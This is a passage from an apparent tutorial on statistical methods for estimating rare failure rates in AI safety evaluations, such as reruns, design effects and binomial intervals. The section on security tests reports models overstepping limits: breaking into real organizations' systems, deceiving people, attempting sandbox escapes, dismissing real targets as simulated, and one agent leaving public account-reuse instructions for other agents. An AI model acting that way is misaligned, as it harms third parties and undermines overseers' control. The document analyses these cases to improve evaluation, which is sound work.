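Real systems fall between the two extremes. In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, one agent attempted 32 test cases five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. The agent failed to complete tasks rather than taking harmful actions, but the same mixture is common in safety tests.

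### The expected rerun rate after one failure

Statisticians often describe systems between the extremes with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, *a* and *b*, set its shape. If the per-input failure rates follow this distribution, their average is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 9.9, the average failure rate is again 1%. About two-thirds of the inputs fail less than once in 1,000 runs, while about 2% fail more than 10% of the time.

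Suppose a tester picks an input at random, runs it once and sees a failure. The probability that it fails again is the probability of two failures in a row divided by the probability of one:

probability of one failure = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

probability of two failures = *a*(*a* + 1) ÷ [(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *b* + 1)]

expected rerun rate = (*a* + 1) ÷ (*a* + *b* + 1)

For *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 9.9, this gives 1.1 ÷ 11, or 10%. The rerun rate is ten times the average because inputs that fail often are more likely to have failed in the test.

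For any distribution of failure rates, the same reasoning gives an expected rerun rate equal to the average failure rate plus the ratio of the variance between inputs to that average. In the uniform system the variance is zero, so the rerun rate stays at 1%. In the concentrated system the variance is 0.0099, and 0.01 + 0.0099 ÷ 0.01 = 1, so the input always fails again.

| System, each with a 1% average | Expected rerun rate after a failure | Chance of no failure in 20 reruns |
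|---|---|---|
| Every input fails 1% of the time | 1% | 82% |
| Beta distribution, *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 9.9 | 10% | 30% |
| 1% of inputs always fail | 100% | 0% |

The tester can update the estimate as reruns come in. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the standard rule. After *k* failures in *n* runs of an input, the rule replaces *a* with *a* + *k* and *b* with *b* + *n* − *k* in the beta distribution for that input's failure rate. In the beta example, one failure followed by 20 clean reruns gives an expected rate of 1.1 ÷ 31, or 3.5%, so the input still looks worse than average. If five of the 20 reruns had failed, the expected rate would be about 20%.

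A tester needs repeated runs of many inputs to estimate *a* and *b*. Feng and colleagues choose the *a* and *b* that make the observed counts of failures most probable. They advise against fitting a curve to each input's observed failure rate when there are few runs, because this treats noisy rates as exact. In their simulations with 159 inputs, ten runs per input gave much better estimates than five, and 50 were almost as good as 1,000. For common attacks, they often found *a* below 1, which means that many inputs had failure rates close to zero. A different set of inputs or a different attack can change both *a* and *b*.

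### Why the rate falls when selected inputs run again

Suppose a tester runs 10,000 inputs once each in the beta system, and about 100 fail. The observed failure rate among those 100 is 100%, but if the tester reruns them, only about 10 will fail, even though the model has not changed. The tester selected inputs that failed, some of them by chance, and most of those pass the next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

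A fall is also expected when the observed rate comes from several runs. An input that failed once in five runs has an observed rate of 20%. In the beta system, its expected rate in new runs is (0.1 + 1) ÷ (10 + 5), or 7.3%. This is a weighted average of the observed 20% and the overall 1%, with a third of the weight on the observed rate. With 90 runs, the observed rate would get 90% of the weight, so the expected fall would be much smaller.

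The fall in failures on a rerun can make a useless repair look effective. If a developer adjusts the model after the first test, reruns the 100 failed inputs and sees 10 failures, the adjustment will seem to have removed 90% of the problem. To find out whether it did anything, the developer also has to rerun the old model on the same inputs. Kadadekar's experiment included this comparison. All 55 inputs had changed before, but when they were rerun, only 22 changed with the standard software and none changed with the new software. The new software therefore reduced the number from 22 to zero, but without the rerun of the standard software, it would have seemed to reduce it from 55.

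A tester who estimates how often an input fails from reruns alone should leave the original failure out of the count. One failure followed by 20 passes counts as 0 failures in 20 runs, because the tester would not have rerun the input if it had passed. Broadwater and Broadwater separated their runs this way on AIRBench. Of the 84 inputs that failed at least once in Gemma's first five runs, eight never failed in 150 new runs. For Qwen, the figure was seven of 771.

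Selecting inputs that passed has the opposite effect. Qwen passed all five runs on 4,923 inputs, but it failed at least once on 790 of them in the new runs.

### What repeated runs of real models found

Larsen tested four models on 876 harmful requests, using 20 configurations of temperature and seed. The label changed at least once for an average of 24.9% of the requests. Larsen then reduced the three labels to two. When partial answers counted as compliance, 17.8% of the requests had a change. Counting them as refusals lowered the figure to 11.4%, which removed more than half of the original instability.

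Stability also varied with the topic of the request. A request was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. This was true of 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen suggests that models are less consistent where the boundary of harm is unclear.

Larsen also measured how well a single run of Llama 3.1 8B predicts the model's usual decision. The label from one run matched the most common label across all 20 configurations 92.5% of the time. When compared with only the five runs at one temperature, agreement was 98.7% at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures are somewhat too high because the single run is part of the group it is compared with. Larsen points out that agreement is 100% by construction when all 20 runs are used. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a similar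 mistake in a rule for deciding when results had become stable. At the last run, the rule compared an average with itself, so every case had to pass.

Studies with more runs per input show how unevenly failures are spread. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, ran four models three times on each input at temperature zero. The average failure rate was 14.4%, but 81.7% of model-input pairs passed all three runs. If every pair had failed at the same rate, only 63% would have passed all three. One model failed much more often than the others, but accounting for each model's own failure rate only raises the expected share to about 65%. Most of the gap between 63% and 81.7% must come from inputs that fail far more often than others, including several that failed all three times.

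Broadwater also reports that failure rates rise with the number of runs, which is misleading if it refers to the average failure rate. In the later AIRBench study, more runs revealed more inputs that can fail but left the averages for Qwen and Gemma almost unchanged. Gemma's average was 0.63% after both five and 150 runs, while the number of inputs that had failed at least once rose from 84 to 290.

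The same confusion affects a comparison in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference*. Gemma 3n E4B and GPT-OSS 20B had similar safety scores after three runs of 90 inputs, 0.978 and 0.989. After 100 runs of the same inputs, their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%. An answer that neither refuses nor causes harm gets half marks in the safety score but counts as a full failure in the failure rate. Scoring the 100 runs with half marks for such answers would put Gemma at about 0.88, still well below 0.978. More runs do not change the expected score, so the remaining gap probably comes from some other difference between the two tests.

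The AIRBench results can also be used to check the beta model. For Qwen, a beta distribution with *a* = 0.044 and *b* = 0.546 matches both the average failure rate and the 771 inputs that failed in the five-run test. It predicts that about 1,460 inputs would fail at least once in 150 runs, and 1,554 did. For Qwen on these inputs, the expected failure rate on a rerun after one failure is about 66%, nearly nine times the average. The researchers used a temperature of only 0.2, and a higher temperature might spread the failures over more inputs.

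The prediction is less accurate for Gemma. A beta distribution that matches its five-run results predicts that about 210 inputs would fail at least once in 150 runs, but 290 did. Very low failure rates may be more common than the beta distribution predicts. False alarms could also explain the gap, because a judge that wrongly flagged 1 safe answer in 10,000 would add about 80 inputs over 150 runs.

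### How many reruns to do

Larsen recommends at least three runs per request, and ten or more for deployment decisions. At temperature zero, one run is enough. For Llama 3.1 8B, three runs matched the most common label 95.1% of the time, and ten runs 97.8%. This is reasonable advice for finding out what a model usually does with a request.

This advice is poor for finding rare failures, because taking the most common label hides them. If an input fails 10% of the time, its usual result is a pass. The majority of three runs will match that result 97% of the time, and Larsen's measure counts this as agreement even if one of the three runs failed. The table gives the chance of seeing at least one failure.

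| Failure rate of the input | 3 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 88% | 29 |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 2% | 2,995 |

A few runs cannot establish that an input always passes or always fails. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), which runs each of its safety tests for coding agents four times, warns about this. An agent that fails a test 20% of the time would still pass all four runs 41% of the time.

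Rerunning the input 20 times is therefore a sensible first step after a failure, since it will usually distinguish an input that fails half the time from one that fails 1% of the time. Twenty runs are too few to distinguish 1% from 0.1%, which takes hundreds or thousands. Angell and colleagues, for example, sampled 10,000 answers per request.

Few testers can run every input hundreds of times, so Broadwater and Broadwater looked for a way to choose which ones to rerun. They trained a program on the five-run results to predict which of the inputs that had passed every time were most likely to fail later. For Qwen, the top-ranked tenth of these inputs contained 25.4% of those that failed in the 150-run test, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice. For Gemma, it contained 18.7%. Ranking inputs by their similarity to ones that had already failed worked almost as well for Qwen, at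 24%. A tester who has found one failure should therefore rerun similar inputs too, even if they passed the first time. A low ranking doesn't prove that an input is safe, since about three-quarters of the Qwen inputs that later failed were outside the top tenth.

If the aim is to estimate the average failure rate, new inputs are usually worth more than reruns. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) explains that reruns reduce the error from chance differences between runs, but not the error from having tested only some of the possible inputs. For *n* inputs with *K* runs each:

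variance of the estimated average = (variance between inputs ÷ *n*) + (average variance within an input ÷ *nK*)

In the beta system with a 1% average, running 100 inputs 20 times each gives a standard error of 0.37 percentage points. Running 2,000 different inputs once each takes the same number of trials and gives a standard error of 0.22 percentage points.

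## Choose the population the rate describes

Rerunning an input shows how often the model fails on that input. Most decisions depend on the average failure rate over many inputs, which changes with the inputs the tester counts. In 2026 Anthropic and a British government institute published figures on Claude models that acted against real organizations during security tests. The failure rate in those figures ranges from less than 1 in 20,000 to more than 80%, depending on which runs one counts.

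### Six runs in 141,006

Developers measure a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's real systems during such an exercise. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

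The three incidents covered six runs, because in four runs of one exercise a model entered the same company's systems. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, so the failure rate was 6 ÷ 141,006, or about 1 run in 23,500. If each incident counts once, the rate was about 1 in 47,000.

That search had missed some transcripts, the records of what a model did in a run. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident among them, which brought the total to seven runs. The company then searched 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

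Seven in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million, almost 3,000 times lower than the July figure, although no model had behaved better. Most of the added transcripts probably came from tasks in which a model had neither the means nor a reason to enter someone else's systems. A tester can make almost any failure rate look small by counting runs like these.

### Rare in the records, common in the scenario

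Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise to see how often its models would do something similar again. The only solution lay outside the permitted scope, on a realistic simulated internet. A language model acting as auditor created the situation and responded to the tested model's actions. A run counted as a failure if the tested model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In 150 runs per model, Claude Mythos 5 failed 82% of the time, Mythos 5.1 33% and Opus 5 31%. The rates for five other models ranged from 12% to 39%.

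An event this common in its scenario can still be rare in the records, because the scenario itself may be rare. The expected number of failures is the number of runs in which the conditions arise, multiplied by the failure rate under those conditions. Anthropic would expect six failures if the conditions arose in 20 of the 141,006 runs and models failed in 30% of those, but also if the conditions arose in 6,000 runs and models failed in 0.1% of them. The records only allow Anthropic to estimate the product, not the two factors separately. The two cases call for different responses, because a model that meets these conditions is dangerous in the first case but almost always behaves well in the second.

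Some of the gap also comes from the scoring. The July count included only cases of unauthorized access to a real system, while the replication counted several other kinds of harm too.

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, covers 122 runs of a single type of exercise, with seven models on two simulated networks. AISI had deliberately allowed access to the live internet, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth was one of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. There were none in the other five models' 44 runs.

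The pooled rate of 10 in 122, or 8%, is not the failure rate of any of the seven models. Mythos 5 failed in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. If AISI had run Mythos 5 twice as often, the pooled rate would have risen to about 12% even though every model behaved the same.

Replaying a run from the middle produced a still higher figure. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted one of AISI's transcripts from a chosen point, and Mythos 5 began the same attack in 83% of the replays. Three other models did so in 0% to 13%. These rates apply only to runs that have already reached that point. AISI's count of nine failures in 43 runs also includes runs that never reach it, which may be most of them.

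| Runs counted | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 481 million transcripts of many kinds | Unauthorized access to a real outside system | 1 in 69 million |
| 141,006 tests with possible internet access | Unauthorized access to a real outside system | 1 in 23,500 |
| 43 runs of Mythos 5 at AISI | Unsanctioned action on the live internet | 21% |
| 150 simulated runs of Mythos 5 | At least one severely harmful action | 82% |
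| Replays of one AISI run by Mythos 5 from a chosen point | Starting the same attack | 83% |

### Why none of these is a deployment rate

Someone deciding whether to release a model wants to know how often it will fail in ordinary use, but none of the rates in the table measures that.

The 141,006 runs mixed different models and exercises. All of them were tests in which a model could have reached the internet, and in the runs that failed, Anthropic had told the model to break into something. Few users give a model such a task. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that it ships with its public models. It later tested its cyber classifiers (programs that block hacking requests) on the three July incidents and found that they would have blocked all three. These runs each lasted between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a failure rate per run can't be applied to a single chat message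 or to an agent that works for a month.

Anthropic warns that its auditor actively tries to draw out harmful behavior, so the 82% is probably higher than the rate a fixed environment would give. The result is also hard to interpret because, in every run with a severely harmful action, the model had described the situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of these runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but took the people it met for bots or actors. Since the model was right that it was in a simulation, it might have held back in a real system. This is only partly reassuring, because in the July incident Mythos 5 also called the real internet a simulation and carried on.

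That objection doesn't apply to AISI's 21%, because its agents acted on the live internet with no auditor steering them. But in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope, and AISI says it cannot tell how likely the behavior is in other contexts.

Anthropic says of its own replication that nobody knows how often its conditions, such as an impossible task and unclear authorization, arise in deployment. Its alignment researchers treat this as a general problem with audits. On their blog, they write that the importance of a striking transcript depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly occur in real use and whether the model would behave the same way outside the audit. A high rate in a simulation doesn't settle either question, however many runs the tester does.

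### A model that stopped on its own

People can misread a single good result in the same way. In one of the July incidents, an internal research model attacked an outside system, realized that the target was real and stopped unprompted. The other two models carried on. Anthropic noted that the model that stopped was the newest of the three, which fit a pattern of more advanced models responding better. It added that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison and that it would need more tests to be confident. Even so, it listed the stop among its reasons for "cautious optimism".

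For the September assessment, Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had stopped, letting it take up to 10 further actions each time. It stopped in only 5.5% of the reruns. The company now thinks the original stop may have been a rare outcome.

One stop looked more informative than it was because the model had many chances to stop. It had taken more than 450 actions since it began breaking into outside systems. Suppose every 10 actions gave it a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping. It would then have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 90% chance within 400. A model that is unlikely to stop at any given moment can therefore be very likely to stop eventually, and an investigator who reads the whole transcript will notice when it does.

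This calculation assumes that the chances are independent, which may not be true. If the model's decisions in a run are strongly correlated, a run that continues past the first few chances may continue indefinitely, and the 5.5% would be close to the share of runs that ever stop. Anthropic says it does not know whether independence or strong correlation is closer to the truth.

The rate also depended heavily on details of the scenario. The model never stopped when Anthropic replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one, and always stopped when Anthropic inserted a statement into the model's reasoning that the company was real. Of the other models rerun from the original point, only Mythos 5.1 did better, stopping in about 14% of reruns. Mythos 5 stopped in under 1%, and the remaining six, including the recent Opus 5, never stopped.

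### Weight each scenario by how often it occurs

To get from rates in scenarios to a rate in use, the tester has to multiply each one by the scenario's frequency and add up the results. If *w*₁ is the share of uses that fall in the first scenario and *p*₁ is the failure rate within it, then

average failure rate = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

The scenarios must not overlap, and the shares must add up to 1. Here is an invented example for a coding agent.

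| Scenario | Share of tasks | Failure rate within it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 98.9% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Task for which the agent lacks a permission | 1% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| Impossible task with open internet access | 0.1% | 30% | 0.030% |
| All tasks | 100% | | 0.036% |

The average is about 1 failure in 2,800 tasks. A test with equal numbers of tasks from each scenario would find a failure rate of about 10%, more than 280 times higher. The test would still be useful because it would measure the rare scenarios far more precisely than a random sample of tasks could. But the tester has to weight each scenario's failure rate by how often the scenario occurs in ordinary use before comparing the result with a limit on that use.

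More than 80% of the failures in the example come from impossible tasks, which make up one task in a thousand. Their share is therefore the most important number in the table, and it is usually the least certain. The average failure rate would rise to about 0.31% if impossible tasks were 1% of the total instead of 0.1%, and fall to about 0.006% if they were 1 in 100,000. Running the impossible task another thousand times would give a more precise estimate of its 30% failure rate, but would barely narrow this fifty-fold range. The tester would learn more by sampling real tasks to see how often they are impossible. Simulated deployment, covered in a later section, is another way to get realistic frequencies.

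Anthropic could do this calculation for training, where it has a record of every episode. It looked for episodes in which a model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website or application was simulated. It graded samples from different families of tasks and weighted the results by the number of episodes in each family. For Mythos 5, the rate on certain computer and website tasks was about 0.65% early in training and 0.14% late in training. The rate over all of the model's training episodes was about 0.025%. These rates are all correct, but the overall rate would badly mislead someone who planned to use the model only to fill in web forms.

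The weights can even change which of two models has the lower failure rate. Besides the capture-the-flag replication, Anthropic tested whether models would try to get out of a sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to contain them, while doing ordinary software work. The company describes Mythos 5 as its worst production model across all the replications, but its chart of sandbox attempts shows 59% for Mythos 5 and 70% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In the capture-the-flag scenario, the rates were 82% for Mythos 5 and 27% for Sonnet 4.6. If the two scenarios are combined, Mythos 5 has the higher failure rate only when capture-the-flag makes up more than a sixth of the tasks. In a third scenario, based on an attack by OpenAI's models on the company Hugging Face, neither model failed.

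A list of scenarios may also omit an important one, which then gets a weight of zero whatever its failure rate. Before the incidents, for example, Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. The tester can roughly bound the effect of such omissions by guessing the share of uses that no listed scenario covers. If that share is 0.5%, the unlisted scenarios can contribute between 0 and 0.5 percentage points to the average failure rate. In the coding example, the average could then be as high as 0.54%, fifteen times the calculated figure.

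### Repeated runs of one scenario

Four of the six runs in the July count came from the same model, Opus 4.7, doing the same exercise. The exercise's fictional company had almost the same name as a real one, and in all four runs the model mistook the real company for its target. With a different name, probably none of the four failures would have happened, so counting them as independent overstates the evidence.

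Statisticians measure this dependence with a correlation, ρ (rho). It is 0 if the result of one run gives no information about another run of the same input, and 1 if all runs of an input have the same result. The effect on an average can be worked out in two steps. Count each failure as 1 and each pass as 0, and let σ² be the variance of a single result. The variance of the sum of *m* runs of one input contains *m* variances and also *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

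variance of the sum = *m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ²

Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = (σ² ÷ *m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Independent runs would give σ² ÷ *m*. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of trials by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would be equally informative. For the four Opus 4.7 runs, a correlation of 0.5 gives a design effect of 2.5 and an effective sample size of 1.6. A correlation of 1 gives an effective sample size of 1.

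The same formula applies to a test of many inputs if each has the same number of runs. Take 100 inputs run 10 times each, with ρ = 0.5:

design effect = 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5

effective sample size = 1,000 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 182

The 1,000 trials carry about as much information about the average as 182 inputs run once each. Going from 10 runs per input to 100 would take ten times as many trials but raise this effective sample size only to 198. More runs per input can never raise it above the number of inputs divided by ρ, which is 200 here.

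For pass-or-fail results, ρ equals the share of the total variance that comes from differences between inputs. It is therefore 0 in the earlier system where every input fails 1% of the time, and 1 in the system where one input in a hundred always fails. A tester can estimate it from reruns. If *p* is the average failure rate and *r* is the expected failure rate when a failed input runs again, then

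ρ = (*r* − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

In Broadwater and Broadwater's test of Qwen, the average was about 7.5% and the fitted beta distribution gave a rerun rate of about 66%, so ρ was about 0.63. Their short test ran each of 5,694 inputs five times and had an effective sample of about 8,100. The long test had 30 times as many trials but an effective sample of only about 9,000, so the extra runs added very little information about the average.

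Anthropic faced the same limit when it paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions could affect real systems. The model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time just after a dangerous action and 17% of the time after other actions. Anthropic explains that sampling more answers at each point would barely have improved the comparison, because answers from the same point are highly correlated. It would have needed more points, but one transcript contains a limited number of dangerous actions.

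Inputs that look separate can also be correlated. The same outside partner had built the exercises in all four of Anthropic's incidents, so one of that partner's habits could have affected many of them. Anthropic restarted each of the three July transcripts just before the harmful actions and recorded how often various models declined to proceed on the next turn. Opus 5 declined every time in the first transcript, almost never in the second and a little under half the time in the third. Thousands more samples from these three points would measure those three rates precisely but provide little information about a fourth situation.

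In AISI's test, some runs directly affected later ones. AISI found that one agent had left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. One failure therefore made others more likely, so the nine failed runs of Mythos 5 provide less information than nine independent failures would. Nobody has published a value of ρ for these runs, but even a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of the 43 runs would give a design effect of 5.2 and an effective sample size of about eight. A tester can prevent this kind of dependence by wiping everything an agent has left behind before starting the next run.

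### A fixed set of questions or a wider population

The design effect matters only if the tester wants to generalize beyond the inputs in the test. If the tester cares only about those 100 inputs, the choice of inputs adds no uncertainty, and every rerun makes the estimated failure rate more precise.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) name the two aims separately in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also known as AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all the potential questions similar to those. The report deals with right and wrong answers, but the same distinction holds for safety tests, with passes in place of right answers.

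Suppose that the 100 inputs run 10 times each have an average failure rate of 10%. The variance of a single result is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With ρ = 0.5, half of this, 0.045, comes from differences between inputs and half from differences between runs of the same input. For the failure rate on these 100 inputs, only the differences between runs count:

standard error = √(0.045 ÷ 1,000) = 0.7 percentage points

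For the failure rate on the wider population, the choice of inputs adds a second source of error:

standard error = √(0.045 ÷ 100 + 0.045 ÷ 1,000) = 2.2 percentage points

A tester who treated the 1,000 results as independent would get a standard error of √(0.09 ÷ 1,000), or 0.9 percentage points. That is too large for the fixed set and less than half the correct value for the wider population.

The choice of population can change the conclusion when a tester compares two models. NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of the work, points out that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. One model is better on the benchmark's questions, but another set of similar questions might reverse the order. The summary also criticizes the common shortcut of dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number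 of questions. The resulting range is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it includes error from sampling questions even though the benchmark's questions are fixed.

Keller and colleagues recommend a third approach, the generalized linear mixed model, which statisticians have long used in other fields. It estimates how capable each AI system is and how difficult each question is, both at once. In a simple version for failures,

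ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] = system effect + question effect

where *p* is the probability that a given system fails on a given question. The logarithm on the left can take any value, so the two effects can simply be added. The model treats the question effects as random draws from a bell curve, and it estimates the width of that curve from the data. Each question's estimate then draws on the results for all the others, much as the beta distribution did for reruns.

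The average failure rate depends on both the system effect and how much the questions vary. If the system effect is −5, the system fails a question of average difficulty about 0.7% of the time. If the question effects have a standard deviation of 2, the average over all questions is about 3.2%, nearly five times higher, because a few questions with high failure rates pull it up. A tester who reports the rate for a typical question as the average would understate the risk by that factor.

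Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 language models and three sets of questions. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averaging, but with narrower ranges. It also separated the variance between questions from the variance within them. In NIST's example, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments were valid. Compared with the logic problems, models were more consistent when they repeated the same table question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. In a safety test with the same pattern, a tester should look for a few inputs that fail nearly every time in the set that resembles the table questions.

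Estimates of difficulty can also expose flaws in the test. In a set of graduate-level science questions, the difficulty for the models was only weakly related to the difficulty the question writers had assigned. The writers may have misjudged their questions, or different things may be hard for models and people. Testers who sort harmful requests into "easy" and "hard" by intuition could also be misjudging how hard the requests are for models.

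The narrower ranges depend on extra assumptions, including the shape of the curve for the question effects. When accuracies are around 83%, we can use the data to check whether that shape is roughly right. But when the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, nearly all the failures come from the far end of the curve, where the test may have no data. This may be why the beta distribution predicted too few failing inputs for Gemma earlier.

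"Similar questions" is also a narrower population than "future uses", so the tester still has to weight a generalized failure rate by how often users send such questions. A mixed model can include a separate effect for each scenario, but estimating how much scenarios differ would take more than the three transcripts that Anthropic replayed.

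## Put a range on the failure rate

After one failure in 100 trials, the best single estimate of the average failure rate is 1%, but the standard 95% range runs from 0.025% to 5.4%, a more than 200-fold difference.

The calculations in this section require independent trials that all have the same probability of failure. A tester can get such trials by drawing each input at random from the chosen population and running it once. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying control programs in simulation, does so by resetting the simulator and drawing new random disturbances before every episode. The tester must also fix the number of trials in advance, because stopping at the first failure requires a different calculation, given in the next section.

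If the trials are correlated, Kaur recommends reporting both the exact interval for the actual count and one from a model that allows for the correlation. She advises against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula, which needs a whole number of independent trials.

### The exact interval for one failure

Clopper and Pearson's exact interval (1934) contains every failure rate that is reasonably compatible with the test result. A 95% interval excludes rates so low that they would produce at least as many failures as the test found less than 2.5% of the time, and rates so high that they would produce that many or fewer less than 2.5% of the time.

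For one failure in *n* trials, the lower end is the rate at which the chance of one or more failures is exactly 2.5%:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.025

With *n* = 100, this gives *p* = 1 − 0.975^(1/100), or 0.025%. The upper end is the rate at which the chance of no failures or one failure is 2.5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.025

This equation has no simple solution, but solving it numerically gives 5.4%. At that rate, 100 trials have a 0.4% chance of no failures and a 2.1% chance of exactly one.

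One failure in 1,000 trials gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.0025% to 0.56% for the failure rate. Both ends are about ten times lower than for one failure in 100 trials, but the top is still more than 200 times the bottom. The width of the range relative to the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of failures, so a tester who wants a precise rate has to collect more failures.

McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, work out how many trials this takes. They argue that the margin of error should be a fraction of the rate itself, because a margin of 5 percentage points is useless when the rate is 0.1%. If *e* is that fraction, the usual approximation is

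*n* ≈ 3.84 × (1 − *p*) ÷ (*e*² × *p*)

To get a margin of error of 40% of the failure rate, a tester therefore needs enough trials to expect about 24 failures, whatever the rate. At a rate of 0.1%, that means 24,000 trials, or about 34,000 with the exact interval.

The exact interval needs more trials because it is wider than necessary. It guarantees at least 95% coverage at every possible rate, and at most rates its coverage is higher. If the true rate is 0.1%, for example, the exact interval from 100 trials contains it 99.5% of the time. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calls the method "wastefully conservative" and recommends it only to people who insist on the guarantee, which safety testers often have good reason to do.

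### No failures and the rule of three

When a test has no failures, the lower end of the interval is zero and only the upper end is of interest. The tester can then put the whole 5% at that end, which gives a one-sided bound:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, or about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. With 20 trials, the rule gives 15% and the exact bound is 13.9%.

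For one failure, the one-sided bound solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, which comes to about 4.7 ÷ *n*.

| Trials | Upper bound, no failures | Upper bound, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 4.66% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.047% |

A single failure therefore raises the upper bound by only about 58%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs 2,995 trials if none fails and about 4,740 if exactly one does. The tester has to choose the number of trials before starting, since adding more only after a failure breaks the assumption that the number is fixed.

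*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the same figure of 2,995 for a detector of AI-written text, where a failure means flagging a document written by a human. It warns that the bound does not give a probability for the true failure rate or predict that future documents will pass. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 0.1% would still pass all 2,995 trials about one time in 20.

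A test with no failures can also be compatible with a large increase in risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance injected to make scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients reacted to the new one. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, so the new agent could cause serious reactions up to 12 times as often as the old one.

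The upper bound is still more useful than a report of zero failures alone, especially if the tester chose a tolerance beforehand. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an evaluation procedure raised no false alarms on 20 components. The paper reports an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate, below its preset tolerance of 20%, and limits the claim to the kinds of component sampled.

### Where simpler formulas mislead

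Many evaluations of language models use a simpler interval based on the normal distribution (the bell curve):

observed rate ± 1.96 × √[observed rate × (1 − observed rate) ÷ *n*]

For one failure in 100, the formula gives a range from −0.95% to 2.95%. A negative failure rate is impossible, and the upper limit is only slightly more than half the exact one. For no failures, the formula gives 0% to 0%, as if the test had proved that the system never fails.

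*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested this formula on simulated evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. That shortfall is modest, but the simulations used true rates drawn evenly from 0% to 100%, so only about one in a hundred was below 1%.

At low rates the formula can do much worse, even in larger tests. Brown and colleagues give the example of a true rate of 0.5%, where coverage falls from 94.5% with 591 trials to 79.2% with 592. The whole drop comes from tests with exactly one failure, which are about 15% of such tests. After one failure, the upper end of the interval is just above 0.5% with 591 trials and just below it with 592, so only the first interval contains the true rate.

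Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. Wilson's method also uses the bell curve, but it calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. The ends are the two values of *p* that solve

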